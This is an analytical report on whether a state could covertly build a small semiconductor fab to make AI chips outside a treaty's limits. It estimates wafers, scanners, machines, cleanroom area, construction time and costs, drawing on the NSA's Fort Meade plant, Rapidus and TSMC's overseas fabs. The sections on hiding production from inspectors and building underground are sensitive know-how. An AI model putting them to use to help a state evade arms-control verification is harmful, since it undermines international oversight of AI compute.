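None of these wafer counts is a serious obstacle for a large manufacturer. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, so it could start the 6,500 wafers for the 7 nm version in under four days. For a secret line with 1,000 wafer starts a month, wafer production would be the limit, and whether the project is practical would depend on the node. Starting all the wafers would take six and a half months at 7 nm, 19 months at 14 nm and more than three years at 28 nm.

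A simpler process can make up part of the difference if it has fewer flaws. At 0.2 flaws per cm², the 7 nm version would take about 15,000 wafers, while a 14 nm line at 0.05 flaws per cm² would need only 13,000 for the same computing power. A state might therefore get its chips sooner from an older process it has mastered than from a finer one it is still learning.

Power matters less at this scale. Servers, networking and cooling could roughly double the figures in the table, which would bring the 28 nm cluster to more than 800 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A country can supply that much power, though it would be hard to hide. To match the largest current cluster, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the processors alone would need about 1,100 megawatts at 7 nm, 2,300 at 14 nm and 4,700 at 28 nm. At that larger scale, a shortage of electricity could delay a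 project using the older nodes even if the state had enough wafers.

Networking becomes a limit sooner for training, where all the chips have to work on one problem and constantly exchange results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019. The largest system in its data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000. The 7 nm cluster would have slightly fewer chips than Colossus. The 14 nm cluster would have about as many processors as Colossus 2, by Musk's figures, and the 28 nm cluster about twice as many.

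Breakdowns also become more frequent with more chips. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes, and a cluster of a million about every 2.6 minutes. Unless the software can work around a lost chip, each failure stops the training run until engineers or automatic systems restart it from the last saved point.

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting them more tightly. Its Ascend 950 "supernode" is designed to make up to 8,192 chips work as one computer, and ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the links cut the delay of each hop from two microseconds to 200 nanoseconds. A full supernode would equal about 4,100 H100s at 8 bits, so a state would have to connect 24 supernodes to match 100,000 H100s. Huawei has the chips and the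 protocol, but it has yet to show publicly that they work at the size it advertises. The system it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and Tom's Hardware could not find the full version on the company's website.

The memory requirement need not grow with the number of processors. If the designers kept the same amount of memory per unit of computing power, the cluster would still need 500,000 HBM stacks, about one per 14 nm chip. At 28 nm there would be only one stack for every two chips, so each pair would have to share a stack or the state would have to obtain more.

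### What "militarily useful" can mean

Whether an older process is good enough depends on what the state wants the chips for. It might want to train a frontier model (one of the most capable), run a model it already has or has stolen, or put chips in weapons.

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 24,000 A100s, according to Patel and colleagues. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) puts the number at about 25,000. In peak speed, 24,000 A100s equal 7,600 H100s. A state could match that with 40,000 H100-like chips made at 14 nm, which would take 1,400 wafers, or 80,000 made at 28 nm, which would take 2,900. So even a 28 nm fab could supply enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation, if engineers could make the cluster work.

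Matching the largest cluster of late 2026 would take two million H100-like chips made at 7 nm. These would need about 72,000 wafers, which a line with 5,000 wafer starts a month could make in a little over 14 months. At 14 nm, it would take nearly six million chips, ten times as many as anyone is known to have connected, and at 28 nm, almost twelve million. A state that wants to compete at that level needs 7 nm or better.

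An agreement that capped the computation used in training could greatly reduce the number of chips a cheater would need to exceed what declared developers use. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed would reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in 29 days. An equally fast cluster of 28 nm chips would need about 10,500 chips, 380 wafers and four megawatts. A cheater with a small 28 nm fab could therefore use more computation than any developer that kept to the ceiling within a few months of starting production.

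*Running a model.* A state that stole a finished model would not need to train one. To run a language model, a processor must read the model's parameters from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. A model with 100 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes. A processor with a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second can read that 32 times a second, so it can generate at most 32 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Each reading can serve many users at once, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit only when there are enough of them.

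The 910C has exactly that bandwidth, and the H100 has 3.35 terabytes per second. For this kind of work, a 7 nm chip can therefore perform nearly as well as a 5 nm one if its maker can get good memory. *Defying Moore* notes that engineers have built HBM connections at 16 nm, and AMD sold a 28 nm graphics processor with an early form of HBM in 2015. The separate copies of a model also need little communication with each other, so a state could divide them among many sites instead of building one enormous cluster.

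Large users still need a lot of arithmetic, especially to process long documents before the model begins replying. Huawei makes one version of the 950 with slower memory for that stage, and another with 2.5 times the memory bandwidth for generating replies and for training. A 14 nm fab would probably be good enough to run a stolen model at a large scale, and a 28 nm fab to run a smaller service, though the chips would use a lot of power. In both cases the supply of HBM may matter more than the node.

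*Weapons.* A drone or missile needs a few small, low-power chips that can recognise objects and steer. At 28 nm and 0.1 flaws per cm², a wafer yields about 580 working dies of 100 mm², so a line that starts 1,000 wafers a month could supply about 580,000 chips a month. Patel and colleagues note that the most effective drones use hardware much like that of phones, and phone makers were using 28 nm processors by about 2013. There is little public evidence on which chips armies use, and a finer node would save battery power or allow a more capable model. But 28 nm is probably sufficient for many of these tasks, and a limit on large AI processors would do little to prevent them.

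### Too expensive, or only more expensive?

The early case against old nodes comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that older AI chips waste so much energy that their overall costs and delays are at least ten times greater than those of state-of-the-art chips. They concluded that working at the frontier without state-of-the-art chips was "virtually impossible". In *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), Khan gave the same factor of ten for cost-effectiveness over a chip's three-year life.

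Khan counts everything at 16 nm and below as state of the art, so his factor of ten compares modern chips with those made at about 28 nm and older. Little can be inferred from it about 14 nm chips, and it is not evidence against 7 nm chips.

Others reply that governments can pay the extra cost. IFP calculated that Chinese companies with Nvidia's older H200 chips could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more, and expected Beijing to cover at least part of the difference. Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would add about 20 percent to the cost of processing a wafer, before losses from lower yield, and thought subsidies would make this economical. Both were writing about China's commercial industry. A secret programme would have other costs but less need to make a profit.

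On the example's figures, the state could afford to make chips at 7 or 14 nm. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 7 nm wafer costs 80 percent as much as a 5 nm wafer, and a 16 nm wafer just under half as much. The silicon for the same computing power would then cost about 1.5 times as much at 7 nm and 2.5 times as much at 14 nm. At 28 nm it might cost up to five times as much. The state would also have to package, test and connect over ten times as many processors, so Khan's factor of ten is plausible for the whole system at 28 nm.

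Energy is the weaker part of the argument. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 28 nm processors would use about $290 million of electricity a year, compared with $50 million for the H100s. Cooling and other equipment could double both figures. The H100s themselves would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so the difference in electricity costs would matter to a company competing on price, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay it.

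A state can't shorten a 38-month production run by paying more for each wafer. It would have to build a larger fab, which would mean finding and hiding more machines and staff. If it kept the small 28 nm line, its first processors would be over three years old when the last ones were ready, and some would already be wearing out.

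## The smallest fab that could do the job

A line that starts 1,000 wafers a month would be tiny by commercial standards. *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?*, a blog post by The Memory Guy, gives typical sizes of about 60,000 wafers a month for DRAM fabs and 100,000 to 300,000 for flash memory fabs. Chipmakers build at this scale because it lowers the cost of each wafer. A government that wants uncounted AI chips can accept expensive wafers, as long as the fab makes enough of them in the time available.

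If the state allowed one year for production and its wafers had as few defects as TSMC's, it would have to start about 540 wafers a month at 7 nm, or 3,200 at 28 nm, to make 100,000 H100-equivalents. With twice as many defects, it would need about 1,250 a month at 7 nm. Matching the largest cluster of late 2026 would take 6,000 wafer starts a month at 7 nm. Lines of 1,000 and 5,000 wafer starts a month cover most of this range.

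### Why commercial fabs are so large

Machines in a fab work at different speeds, and a large fab can match them better by installing more of the slower ones. The Memory Guy explains this with an imaginary factory that sands, paints and dries wafers. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painter two and a dryer seven. The smallest factory in which no machine stands idle has 14 sanders, 21 painters and six dryers, and it finishes 42 wafers an hour. A factory with one machine of each kind finishes only two an hour, because the painter can't go any faster. For the same output, factories this small need about 50 percent more machines than the larger one.

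Idle machines are costly because about half the cost of processing a flash wafer is depreciation, the value the plant loses as it ages. The post cites a model by Scotten Jones of the consultancy IC Knowledge, in which a wafer costs 50 percent more in a fab making 8,000 a month than in one making a million. At 70,000 a month, it costs only 5 percent more. A logic fab has a different mix of machines, so these figures are only a rough guide for AI chips.

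Khan (2021) wrote in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that rising costs, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how leave only a few firms able to make state-of-the-art chips profitably. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further, arguing that the industry will stay centralised because splitting it into small fabs would raise prices. Both arguments are about firms that have to sell their chips. Even for those firms, Chip History's industry newsletter *The Chip Insider* doubts that economies of scale explain the largest fabs, and suggests that companies might not have built them without heavy subsidies.

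There was once a commercial case for small fabs too. In Semiconductor Digest's *Minifabs lower barriers to 300mm* (1999), David Lam, who founded the equipment maker Lam Research, proposed "minifabs" that would make about 10,000 wafers a month. He calculated that if machines ran for 500 hours a month, each process step would need only one machine handling 20 wafers an hour, a modest speed. The industry built much larger fabs anyway. Lam's calculation still holds, but he also warned that a machine with half the speed doesn't cost half as much or take up half the space. Once a fab is down to one machine of each kind, making fewer wafers saves very little.

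### How many scanners

Scanners are the hardest machines to obtain, so their number matters most. For each type of scanner, the number is

scanners = (wafers per month × exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × working hours per month)

rounded up to a whole machine. An exposure here means one pass of a wafer through the scanner, during which the machine prints every die on it.

Manufacturers rarely publish the number of exposures per wafer, so the figures below are assumptions. They include 35 exposures at every node for coarse layers, which a fab can print on dry DUV scanners. These are simpler than immersion scanners because they don't use a film of water. For fine layers, the figures include 10 immersion exposures at 28 nm and 50 at 7 nm, where the fab has to split many layers over several exposures. At 5 nm, 15 EUV exposures replace many of the immersion exposures, so only 25 immersion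 exposures remain.

Lam's 500 working hours allow for maintenance and breakdowns. The assumed speeds are 150 wafers an hour for both kinds of DUV scanner and 80 for EUV. The EUV figure is cautious, since Jacobs writes in *Japan wants back into the chip race* that a current model can process hundreds of wafers an hour. A new line with inexperienced operators would probably run well below that rate.

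A 7 nm line with 5,000 wafer starts a month, for example, needs 250,000 immersion exposures a month. One scanner can make 75,000, so the line needs four (3.3 rounded up).

| Node and scanner | Exposures per wafer | At 1,000 wafer starts a month | At 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, immersion | 10 | 0.13, so 1 | 0.67, so 1 |
| 28 nm, dry DUV | 35 | 0.47, so 1 | 2.3, so 3 |
| 7 nm, immersion | 50 | 0.67, so 1 | 3.3, so 4 |
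| 7 nm, dry DUV | 35 | 0.47, so 1 | 2.3, so 3 |
| 5 nm, EUV | 15 | 0.38, so 1 | 1.9, so 2 |
| 5 nm, immersion | 25 | 0.33, so 1 | 1.7, so 2 |
| 5 nm, dry DUV | 35 | 0.47, so 1 | 2.3, so 3 |

The small line needs two scanners at 28 or 7 nm and three at 5 nm. The larger one needs four at 28 nm and seven at 7 or 5 nm. If the scanners ran at half the assumed speed, the small line would need at most one more, while the larger one would need three to six more. The estimate for the small line is therefore fairly safe, even though its inputs are rough.

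One scanner of each type could handle up to about 1,500 wafers a month at 7 nm and 2,100 at 28 or 5 nm. A state that wanted only 300 wafers a month would need the same scanners as one that wanted 1,500, so it would have little reason to build a smaller line.

A 7 nm line that could make 100,000 H100-equivalents in well under a year might contain only one immersion scanner. Inspectors would need an almost perfect count of scanners to rule out such a line.

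### The other machines and the room they need

Scanners are only a small part of a fab. Most of the other machines, such as those for deposition and etching, come in several kinds that can't replace one another. For instance, engineers keep copper away from machines that handle bare transistors, because traces of copper ruin the transistors.

The scanner formula works for these machines too, with process steps in place of exposures. Assume that a 7 or 5 nm wafer goes through 1,000 steps on 80 kinds of machine, and a 28 nm wafer through 500 steps on 60 kinds. If the average machine handles 50 wafers an hour and runs 500 hours a month, it can carry out 25,000 steps a month. A 7 nm line that starts 1,000 wafers a month requires a million steps a month, enough work for 40 machines. But it needs at least 80 machines, one of each kind, and probably about 90, because a few kinds will have more work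 than one machine can do.

Starting 5,000 wafers a month takes the capacity of 200 machines. Rounding up to whole machines adds about half a machine for each kind, for a total of 240. The next table also gives the cleanroom area, assuming 20 square metres per machine, including aisles.

| Line | Machines | Cleanroom (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, 1,000 wafer starts a month | 65 | 1,300 |
| 28 nm, 5,000 | 130 | 2,600 |
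| 7 or 5 nm, 1,000 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 7 or 5 nm, 5,000 | 240 | 4,800 |

These totals could easily be wrong by half, but one real fab suggests they are in the right range. Rapidus, a state-backed company building a 2 nm fab on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, had connected more than 200 machines by June 2025, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* (Tom's Hardware). It plans to begin mass production at about 6,000 wafers a month, though it may need more machines by then.

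By the same method, a commercial 7 nm fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month would have about 2,000 machines, or 41 per thousand monthly wafer starts. The 5,000-wafer line has 48 per thousand, and the 1,000-wafer line has 90. So most of the reduction in machines per wafer from sharing them is reached by 5,000 wafers a month, while the smallest line needs about twice as many machines per wafer as a large fab. It would also need more staff and utilities per wafer.

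Gwern gives the cleanroom area of Intel's Fab 32 in Arizona as 184,000 square feet (about 17,000 square metres), in a plant with more than five times that floor area. A 7 nm line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would need about a tenth of that cleanroom area. If the rest of the plant shrank in proportion, the total floor area would be nearly 10,000 square metres, about as much as a medium-sized warehouse.

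The project would also need space to package and test chips and to find out why they fail. Rapidus (2026) announced an analysis centre beside its fab and a packaging line in a nearby Seiko Epson plant. A secret project could also spread out its buildings to make each less conspicuous, but it would then have to move wafers between them.

### What goes wrong on a tiny line

Unlike a large fab, a line with only one machine of each kind can't send wafers to another machine when one breaks down. Suppose each machine has one serious breakdown every five years and is out of action for two weeks while engineers wait for a part. A line with 80 machines would have 16 such breakdowns a year, and at least one machine would be out of action 46 percent of the time.

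Output would fall by less than 46 percent, because the rest of the line can keep working while wafers pile up in front of the broken machine. A machine that is normally busy half the time could clear a two-week backlog in two weeks. The immersion scanner on the 7 nm line, which is busy two-thirds of the time, would take four weeks. Some wafers would still be lost, because a freshly cleaned wafer starts to oxidise in air and has to go through its next step within hours.

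Spares would solve most of this. If the fab had two machines of every kind, both machines of some kind would be down at the same time for only about two days a year. The 7 nm line would then have at least 160 machines and 3,200 square metres of cleanroom. The spares could also raise output, because the line's two immersion scanners could handle 3,000 wafers a month when nothing was broken. A state that could obtain only one EUV scanner would not have this protection at 5 nm.

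The other drawback is idle machines. In the line with 1,000 wafer starts a month, the EUV scanner would run for 38 percent of its available hours, and the immersion scanner at 28 nm for only 13 percent. A company could hardly justify buying a scanner for so little work. A state building a secret fab could spare the money more easily than the scanners, because it would have to build or divert each one.

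A small line with idle machines could process wafers one at a time, as Rapidus does, without losing much output. Most fabs clean and heat wafers in batches. Processing them individually makes the equipment slower and more expensive, as Tom's Hardware notes, but according to Jacobs it lets engineers adjust each step as they go and collect detailed data on every wafer.

### Small fabs that made products

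The closest precedent is a chip plant at the headquarters of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Fort Meade, Maryland. *What's really inside a secret chips project* (Mui, 2024) reports that the NSA hired a company in the 1980s to build the plant for the agency's own intelligence needs. The chipmaker National Semiconductor ran it from 1990.

The NSA's plant cost more than $200 million and typically started 1,000 wafers a month, according to Rhea's late-1990s article *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*. It had a cleanroom of about 1,900 square metres and a packaging centre of 450. The cleanroom was slightly larger than the estimate above for a 7 nm line of the same capacity, even though the NSA's process was far simpler, so the estimate may be low. The plant's wafers were also only six inches across, a quarter of the area of modern ones, so its monthly output had the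 same area as about 250 modern wafers.

About 150 chip designs were in production at once, and customers usually waited 12 weeks for an order, or three if it was urgent. The NSA put yields at 80 to 90 percent for small dies and around 15 percent for large ones, which it called comparable to the industry average. These figures come from the agency's marketing director, who was looking for customers at the time. If they are right, a very small plant can have ordinary yields.

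The NSA's plant at Fort Meade made features as small as 500 nanometres, and the agency planned to reach 220 by July 2000. The plant eventually closed because the agency's needs were too narrow to support it, according to Mui. The NSA offered its services to other parts of the government, but upgrading the plant was too expensive, and it became obsolete.

A secret AI chip fab would have narrow demand, perhaps for a single processor design. It could still stay open, because the government would want all the chips it could make and might need it for only a few years. But if commercial manufacturers kept improving, a small fab that couldn't afford to move to a finer node would fall further behind them every year.

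The Pentagon has since relied on commercial fabs. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes how the Pentagon gave IBM a ten-year contract for secure chips under a programme that began in 2004. IBM then sold its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing processes finer than 12 nm in 2018. That left the military without guaranteed access to the most advanced chips. In 2024, the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a protected facility for military chips. Mui reports that Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive at the time, called the idea "a little thing on top of a big commercial thing".

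The United States could have built another small fab but chose to share a large one. A cheating state might do the same, hiding its production among the permitted wafers of a declared fab, where the machines and engineers are already in place. It would then have to deceive inspectors inside the building.

At least one government fab still worked on a small scale after Fort Meade. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has described making small numbers of custom radiation-resistant chips with 350 nm features. The two plants are good evidence that a government can run a small fab and get useful chips from it, but not that it could do so at 7 nm, which needs many more steps and much finer control.

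### Small fabs that make prototypes

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has developed the smallest fab. AIST's *Minimal Fab* describes a set of compact machines that need no cleanroom and process wafers half an inch across. AIST says the system cuts manufacturing costs to between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual level, and offers it for trial production and small orders.

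Minimal Fab could not make an H100, because the die has more than six times the area of the system's whole wafer. The largest square die that would fit covers about 80 mm². To process as much silicon as 1,000 standard wafers a month, a minimal fab would need to process about 560,000 of its small wafers, or one every three seconds at each step. Minimal Fab is a cheap way to make small numbers of simple chips and is almost irrelevant to AI processors.

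Research lines use full-sized wafers and the most advanced machines. The best known belongs to imec, a Belgian institute where chipmakers and equipment suppliers develop future processes together. IBM used similar facilities in Albany, New York, to develop the 2 nm process it announced in 2021. Such lines exist to test whether a process can work, so a few good test structures may be enough, but a secret fab has to make the same large chip thousands of times.

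Rapidus shows how far apart these two goals are. It licensed IBM's process in 2022 and joined imec's main research programme in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. It started building in September 2023, made its first EUV exposure in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July. The company, founded in 2022, went from groundbreaking to a prototype in less than two years.

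Sixteen months later, Rapidus reportedly still had no working SRAM, the fast memory that takes up much of a modern processor. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, explains that individual transistors are easier to make than circuits that combine them. A memory block contains millions of nearly identical cells, so small variations between transistors can make it fail. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung* adds that Rapidus should have passed this stage in summer 2026 and also had trouble with dust in its cleanrooms. The reports rely on unnamed insiders, and the company would not discuss the technical problems.

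Rapidus still plans to begin mass production by March 2028, but World Journal's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the company will start with small numbers of standard chips for uses such as cars and robots. Full production of high-performance AI chips, which a secret fab would have to make first, would follow in fiscal 2028 or later.

The pilot line has also been expensive. *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), caps state support at a total of 2.35 trillion yen, about $15 billion, for fiscal 2022 to 2026. Of this, 0.3 trillion yen is for packaging and the rest is for making wafers. The official aim is to build a pilot line and prove the process with test chips. Much of the money goes on research that a fab copying an established process could skip, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of a secret line.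 Rapidus has not published the pilot line's capacity or yield, and the 6,000 wafers a month, rising to 25,000, are only a plan.

Rapidus has a harder task than most cheaters would, because it is trying to turn a research process into a product at a node that only the leading manufacturers have mastered. A state with a declared 7 nm fab could copy a process that already works, so it could plausibly run a small 7 nm line, although nobody has publicly shown one that works without a large fab behind it. A 28 nm line would be closer to what the NSA and Sandia achieved. At 5 nm with EUV, a newcomer would probably face many of the same problems as Rapidus and would have to solve them in secret.

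## Constructing the building and cleanroom

A commercial fab is usually ready to make chips a little under two years after construction starts. A smaller fab needs less concrete and pipework, but its builders must complete the same stages.

### From foundations to clean air

Builders first need a site with little ground vibration. A scanner has to place each pattern within a few nanometres of the one below it, so tremors too faint to feel can ruin a wafer. VerWey (2021) notes in the CSET policy brief *No Permits, No Fabs* that companies look for sites that have few earthquakes and are away from highways, airports and railways.

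The floor provides much of the protection against vibration. According to Tata Consulting Engineers' *Why Vibration Isolation Matters in Semiconductor Fabs and OSAT Facilities*, many fabs have thick concrete "waffle" slabs, which are stiff and heavy. Mounts under the machines can't fully correct slow movements of a weak floor, so mistakes in the floor are hard to repair later. STRUCTURE magazine's *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* adds that builders keep large utility equipment away from the cleanroom and put pipes on springs.

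The building's shell goes up around the cleanroom floor. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical Intel fab as about 21 metres tall, with four levels, three of which support the cleanroom. Fans above the cleanroom push air through filters in its ceiling and down through holes in its floor. Pumps, pipes and electrical equipment fill the levels below.

Contractors call the work up to this point the base build. Featherstone, a construction executive, writes that it ends when the building reaches positive air pressure, meaning air leaks out of the cleanroom instead of in. Crews have to control dust long before then because dirt left in the lower levels can spread later.

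The remaining work is mostly utilities:

- *Power.* VerWey reports that a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and the supply has to be steady. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab there closed for several weeks, at a cost of more than $270 million.
- *Ultrapure water.* A modern fab uses around 19 million litres of water a day. A treatment plant removes almost everything dissolved in it before the water touches a wafer.
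- *Gases and chemicals.* Many are toxic or catch fire in air, so they need sealed pipes, leak detectors and separate storage. Testing the purity of chemicals from a new plant can take up to 12 months, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*.
- *Exhaust treatment.* Burners and scrubbers destroy or capture harmful gases that leave the machines. Acids, solvents and flammable gases need separate systems.

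Crews then connect the machines. Semiconductor Digest gives an average of 50 connections per machine, so the 240 machines in a 7 nm line that starts 5,000 wafers a month would need about 12,000 connections.

Few public sources report how long each stage takes. *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning* (Quinn 2026), a software vendor's marketing page, gives 12 to 18 months for the base build, 6 to 12 for distributing utilities and 6 to 12 for installing machines. Done one after another, these stages would take between two and three and a half years. Builders save time by starting to dig before the drawings are finished and by laying pipes in one part of the building while crews work on another. But they can't install a scanner until the room around it is clean.

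### How long fabs have taken

VerWey calculated that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to production, not counting permits and preparation. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports more recent figures that include permits and design. They come from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs.

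| Region | Start of construction to production, 1990–2020 (months, VerWey) | Construction (months, Exyte) | Permits, design and construction (months, Exyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 | – | – |
| South Korea | 20 | – | – |
| Taiwan | 21 | 13 | 19 |
| Europe (VerWey includes the Middle East) | 23 | 24 | 34 |
| China | 23 | – | – |
| Americas (Exyte: United States) | 24 | 24 | 38 |
| South-East Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 26 | 16 | 23 |

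The two sets of figures don't match well. South-East Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's data but the second fastest in Exyte's. It is also unclear what Exyte's totals include. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* says the 19 months in Taiwan end at handover, while Semiconductor Digest describes the American total as ending when the fab can start making wafers.

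Exyte's figures show that design and construction overlap in Taiwan, where permits and design can take up to 13 months but construction starts in the sixth month.

VerWey also found that the average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. In China, it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when the country built 95 new fabs. China's largest fabs, with at least 100,000 wafer starts a month, took an average of 655 days, compared with 701 for all its fabs. Foreign companies ran most of the advanced ones, so their experience may explain the speed. Still, the data give no reason to think that a very small fab would be much quicker to build than a large one.

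### Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC recently built two fabs abroad, one in Phoenix, Arizona, and one in Kumamoto, Japan. They show how much construction time can vary, even for the same company.

| | Arizona, first fab | Kumamoto, first fab |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 4 nm | 28 to 12 nm |
| Announcement | May 2020 | late 2021 |
| Ground-breaking | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| First machines | December 2022 | by January 2024 |
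| Volume production | early 2025 | December 2024 |
| Ground-breaking to volume production | about 45 months | 32 months |

TIME's *Taiwanese Chipmaker Plans to Build $12 Billion Factory in Arizona* (2020) reported that TSMC planned to finish its Arizona fab by 2024. Construction began in April 2021, according to a fact sheet on SemiWiki, and TSMC held a ceremony for the first machine in December 2022. The fab began making engineering wafers to test the process in April 2024, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). *Epilogue* (2026), part of a case study of Arizona's chip industry, puts the start of volume production in early 2025, about a year late.

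Crews in Kumamoto worked around the clock, and TSMC was moving in machines by early January 2024, according to TrendForce's *Completion of TSMC's Kumamoto Plant, Grand Opening on 2/24* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024) reported that mass production began that December.

The first machines arrived at both Kumamoto and Arizona roughly 20 months after ground-breaking. Kumamoto then took about another year to reach volume production, and Arizona took more than two. So most of the difference arose while crews were finishing the building, installing machines and testing the process. However, a ceremony for the first machine doesn't prove that the rest of the cleanroom was ready, and Arizona's 4 nm process would have taken longer to set up anywhere.

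Permits explain part of the delay. In Taiwan, a chip company generally needs one permit from a central authority, but in Arizona TSMC needed thousands of approvals from four levels of government, according to Goodman's *18,000 reasons it's so hard to build a chip factory in America*. Phoenix had never had a fab of this kind, so TSMC spent $35 million on specialists who helped officials write some 18,000 rules. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the fab took at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*.

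United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese company that builds cleanrooms for TSMC, told Nikkei Asia that it had underestimated how long permits would take and how detailed American blueprints had to be. One electrical inspection that it expected to take a day took three months. Crews from different trades argued over whose work should come first. TSMC had trouble finding people who could install the machines, so it brought in more than 500 experienced workers from Taiwan, which led to a dispute with local unions.

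Other American projects have been slow too. Micron, an American memory maker, now expects construction of its first fab in New York State to run from the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030, according to The Central New York Business Journal. The earlier plan allowed about two and a half years. Micron said it based the change on the industry's experience with new American fabs, according to Construction Dive.

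A government could exempt its own secret project from permits and order crews to work at night, but it would find it harder to make up for a lack of experienced builders. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte told an industry conference that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details found in Western ones, because the builders already know what to do. China has built 95 new fabs in a decade, so it probably has enough experienced builders. A state with little chip industry would be more likely to repeat Arizona's delays.

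### What the building costs

Blaschitz put the cost of a large modern fab at more than $20 billion in 2025, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building and its utilities. His example fab has 2,000 machines and a 40,000 m² cleanroom. By the earlier estimate, 2,000 machines are enough for about 50,000 wafer starts a month at 7 nm. The building and utilities would then cost $80,000 to $120,000 for each monthly wafer start, or $100,000 to $150,000 per square metre of cleanroom.

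Other figures roughly agree on the building's share of the total cost. VerWey gives 20 to 40 percent for the shell. Exyte says construction costs about twice as much in the West as in Taiwan, while machines cost about the same, and the total is around 20 percent higher than in Asia. Exyte's figures imply that the building accounts for about a fifth of the cost in Asia.

Buildings for older processes can be cheaper. Evertiq's *TSMC formally opens its $8.6bn Japanese foundry* gives the total cost of the Kumamoto fab, which has about 45,000 m² of cleanroom according to DIGITIMES. If the building accounted for 20 to 40 percent of that total, it cost between $38,000 and $76,000 per square metre of cleanroom, about half of Exyte's figure.

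A 7 nm line with 5,000 wafer starts a month needs a cleanroom of about 4,800 m², or 12 percent of the one in Blaschitz's example. If every cost scaled with cleanroom area, the building and utilities would cost $480 million to $720 million. The costs of steel, concrete, wall panels, air filters and the pipes to each machine do scale roughly this way.

Other costs shrink much less. The line still needs a complete design, a connection to the grid, backup power, a full water-treatment plant and a separate system for each kind of exhaust. Engineers who design chemical plants often use a rule of thumb for such cases:

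cost of small plant = cost of large plant × (small capacity ÷ large capacity)^0.6

With a ratio of 0.12, this gives 28 percent of the large plant's cost, or $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Together, the two methods suggest a range of about $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion. At $1 billion, near the middle of that range, the building would cost $200,000 per monthly wafer start, about twice the figure for a commercial fab.

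A 28 nm line with 5,000 wafer starts a month needs about 2,600 m² of cleanroom. At Kumamoto's prices, its building might cost between $100 million and $600 million. By the same rule, a line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would need a building costing more than half as much, so a state that cut capacity by 80% would save less than half the cost of the building.

### What secrecy would add

No government has published the cost of a hidden fab, so the estimates below for secret sites are inferences from the costs of ordinary fabs and military bunkers. They are for a 7 nm line with 5,000 wafer starts a month, and the times run from the start of construction until the building is ready for machines.

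| Site | Building and utilities | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New site, no secrecy | $0.5–1.7 billion | 18–24 months |
| Existing industrial site, in secret | $0.5–2 billion | 2–3 years |
| Underground, in secret | $0.6–3.6 billion | 3–5 years |

Two American bunkers indicate the cost of building underground. Between about 1959 and 1962, the US government built a shelter for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, while the hotel was adding a new wing. The shelter had about 10,500 m² of floor space and reportedly cost $14 million, or about $14,000 per square metre in today's money. The Cheyenne Mountain command centre in Colorado, which engineers blasted out of granite, cost about $142 million. Its chambers and tunnels cover about two hectares, so it cost around $70,000 per square metre in today's money, including the buildings and equipment inside.

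Fabs vary in how much space they need besides the cleanroom. ConstructConnect reports that the cleanroom will take up half of each of Micron's New York fabs, but it takes up less than a fifth of Intel's Fab 32. At these proportions, the 5,000-wafer line would need between 10,000 and 26,000 m² in all. Putting it underground would add about $140 million for the smaller size at the Greenbrier's cost, and $1.9 billion for the larger size at Cheyenne Mountain's cost. Some of this would replace the cost of an ordinary shell, but a fab also has to bring in far more fresh air and remove more heat than a bunker, and its levels are taller, which would raise the cost.

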